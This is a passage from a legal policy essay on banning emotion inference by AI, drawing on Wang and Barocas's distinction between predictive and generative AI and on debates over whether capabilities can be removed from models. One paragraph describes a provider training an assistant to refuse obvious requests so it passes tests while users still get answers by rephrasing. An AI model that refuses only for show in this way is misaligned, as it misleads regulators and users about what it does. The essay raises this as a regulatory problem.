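Bans that depend on a product's purpose or training suit older kinds of AI better than general-purpose models. Wang and Barocas (2025) call these older kinds predictive systems in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. The developer of such a system starts with a task and collects examples labelled with the right answers, as the maker of an emotion scanner does with photographs of faces. The developer and the customer usually know what the system is for, and a tester can check its answers against labelled examples that the developer held back from training.

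Generative models, such as language models, have no single task. Customers adapt them later, so the same model can behave very differently in two products. Wang and Barocas therefore doubt that tests of the underlying model can reveal much about the harm a product will do. They criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 for requiring developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm. They would regulate uses and consequences instead. Coglianese and Crum similarly think regulators can often write detailed specifications for single-function tools but not for multifunctional ones.

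The distinction helps explain what a developer can do to comply, but it is a poor guide to which products a law should cover. Wang and Barocas acknowledge that companies also use generative models for decisions about hiring, lending and housing, which raise the same concerns as predictive systems. For example, a job candidate is no better off if an employer replaces an emotion scanner with a general-purpose assistant used for the same purpose.

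The technical boundary between generative models and other models is also unclear. Google's BERT learned by filling in missing words, much as generative models learn, but it does not write fluent text. Yet RoBERTa, a closely related model, roughly matched GPT-4o in the Reddit test of emotion words. The statement "The candidate seemed nervous" is a classification whether a scanner or an assistant produces it, so a law could avoid this boundary by referring to outputs and decisions, as Colorado's does.

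### Wrongly assuming that a capability is separable

Lawmakers who think of emotion inference as a component may write a ban that covers far too much or far too little. If the ban applies to any product capable of inferring emotions, it covers every good general-purpose assistant, and authorities have to choose which of many offenders to pursue. If it applies only to products intended for inferring emotions, it misses any general-purpose assistant whose provider doesn't mention that use.

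A ban that providers cannot really comply with also encourages them to comply only on paper. A provider might forbid the use in its terms and train the assistant to decline the most obvious question. It could then show an authority clean test results while employers still got their answers by rephrasing. The lawyer's essay on AGI compares this to tax avoidance, in which a company obeys the letter of the law but still achieves most of what the law was meant to prevent. Wang and Barocas describe a similar response to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. The rules targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also alter a plant's genes. Replacing a prohibited video with its transcript would evade a ban in a similar way.

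If authorities instead enforced such a ban strictly, people would lose lawful uses. A chatbot might no longer detect that a user is suicidal, and a therapist might no longer get useful notes. Strict enforcement could also hinder research. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly declares that supervised academic research on AI in mental health care is "categorically distinct" from commercial AI therapy and that such research could widen access to treatment.

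A capability ban that applied to whoever sold the finished product would be especially difficult for small companies that build on someone else's model. A start-up that makes recruitment software with a provider's API cannot change the model's parameters, so it would be liable for something only its supplier could fix. Wang and Barocas point out that a few suppliers have great market power, so a small customer can hardly demand a different model. They also warn that once one company has adapted another's model, courts may struggle to establish whose work caused the harm.

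Horiuchi proposes dividing duties according to what each company controls. The model's provider would document its limits and take feasible precautions, while the organisation using the model would have to show that it works for the intended use. Neither could escape responsibility through a contract. This seems fairer than giving everyone the same duty, but the provider would have to share information about its model that customers may not currently get.

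### Wrongly assuming that it is inseparable

The industry coalition that opposed AB 1064 went too far when it also told legislators that there was "no way to separate" an AI model from the chatbot built on it. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model as two products with different safeguards. If legislators accepted the coalition's claim, they might excuse companies from withholding a capability as well as from removing it. Even if nobody can remove emotion inference from an assistant, its provider can still take steps to withhold it from employers.

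Removal also works much better for some capabilities than for others. A law that exempted every capability of a general-purpose model would therefore excuse developers from using methods that already work for some capabilities, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

Wang and Barocas would allow rules based on a model's technical properties under three conditions. Rules on uses must be demonstrably impractical. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rules must do more good than harm. Rules on a model's knowledge of how to build biological weapons could plausibly meet all three conditions, because punishing the user afterwards may be too late. Rules on a model's ability to infer emotions at work would probably fail the first, since a legislature can prohibit employers from using it that way.

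A law can leave open which capabilities are separable. If a provider says removal is impossible, the law could require it to document which methods it tried, how much of the capability came back after retraining, and what else the model lost. The law could also tie the duty to the state of the art, as the EU's deepfake ban does for safeguards. Unlearning has improved quickly, so a statute that declared removal impossible because of the 2024 results would already be out of date for knowledge of dangerous biology, which the best methods of 2026 make much harder to restore by retraining.
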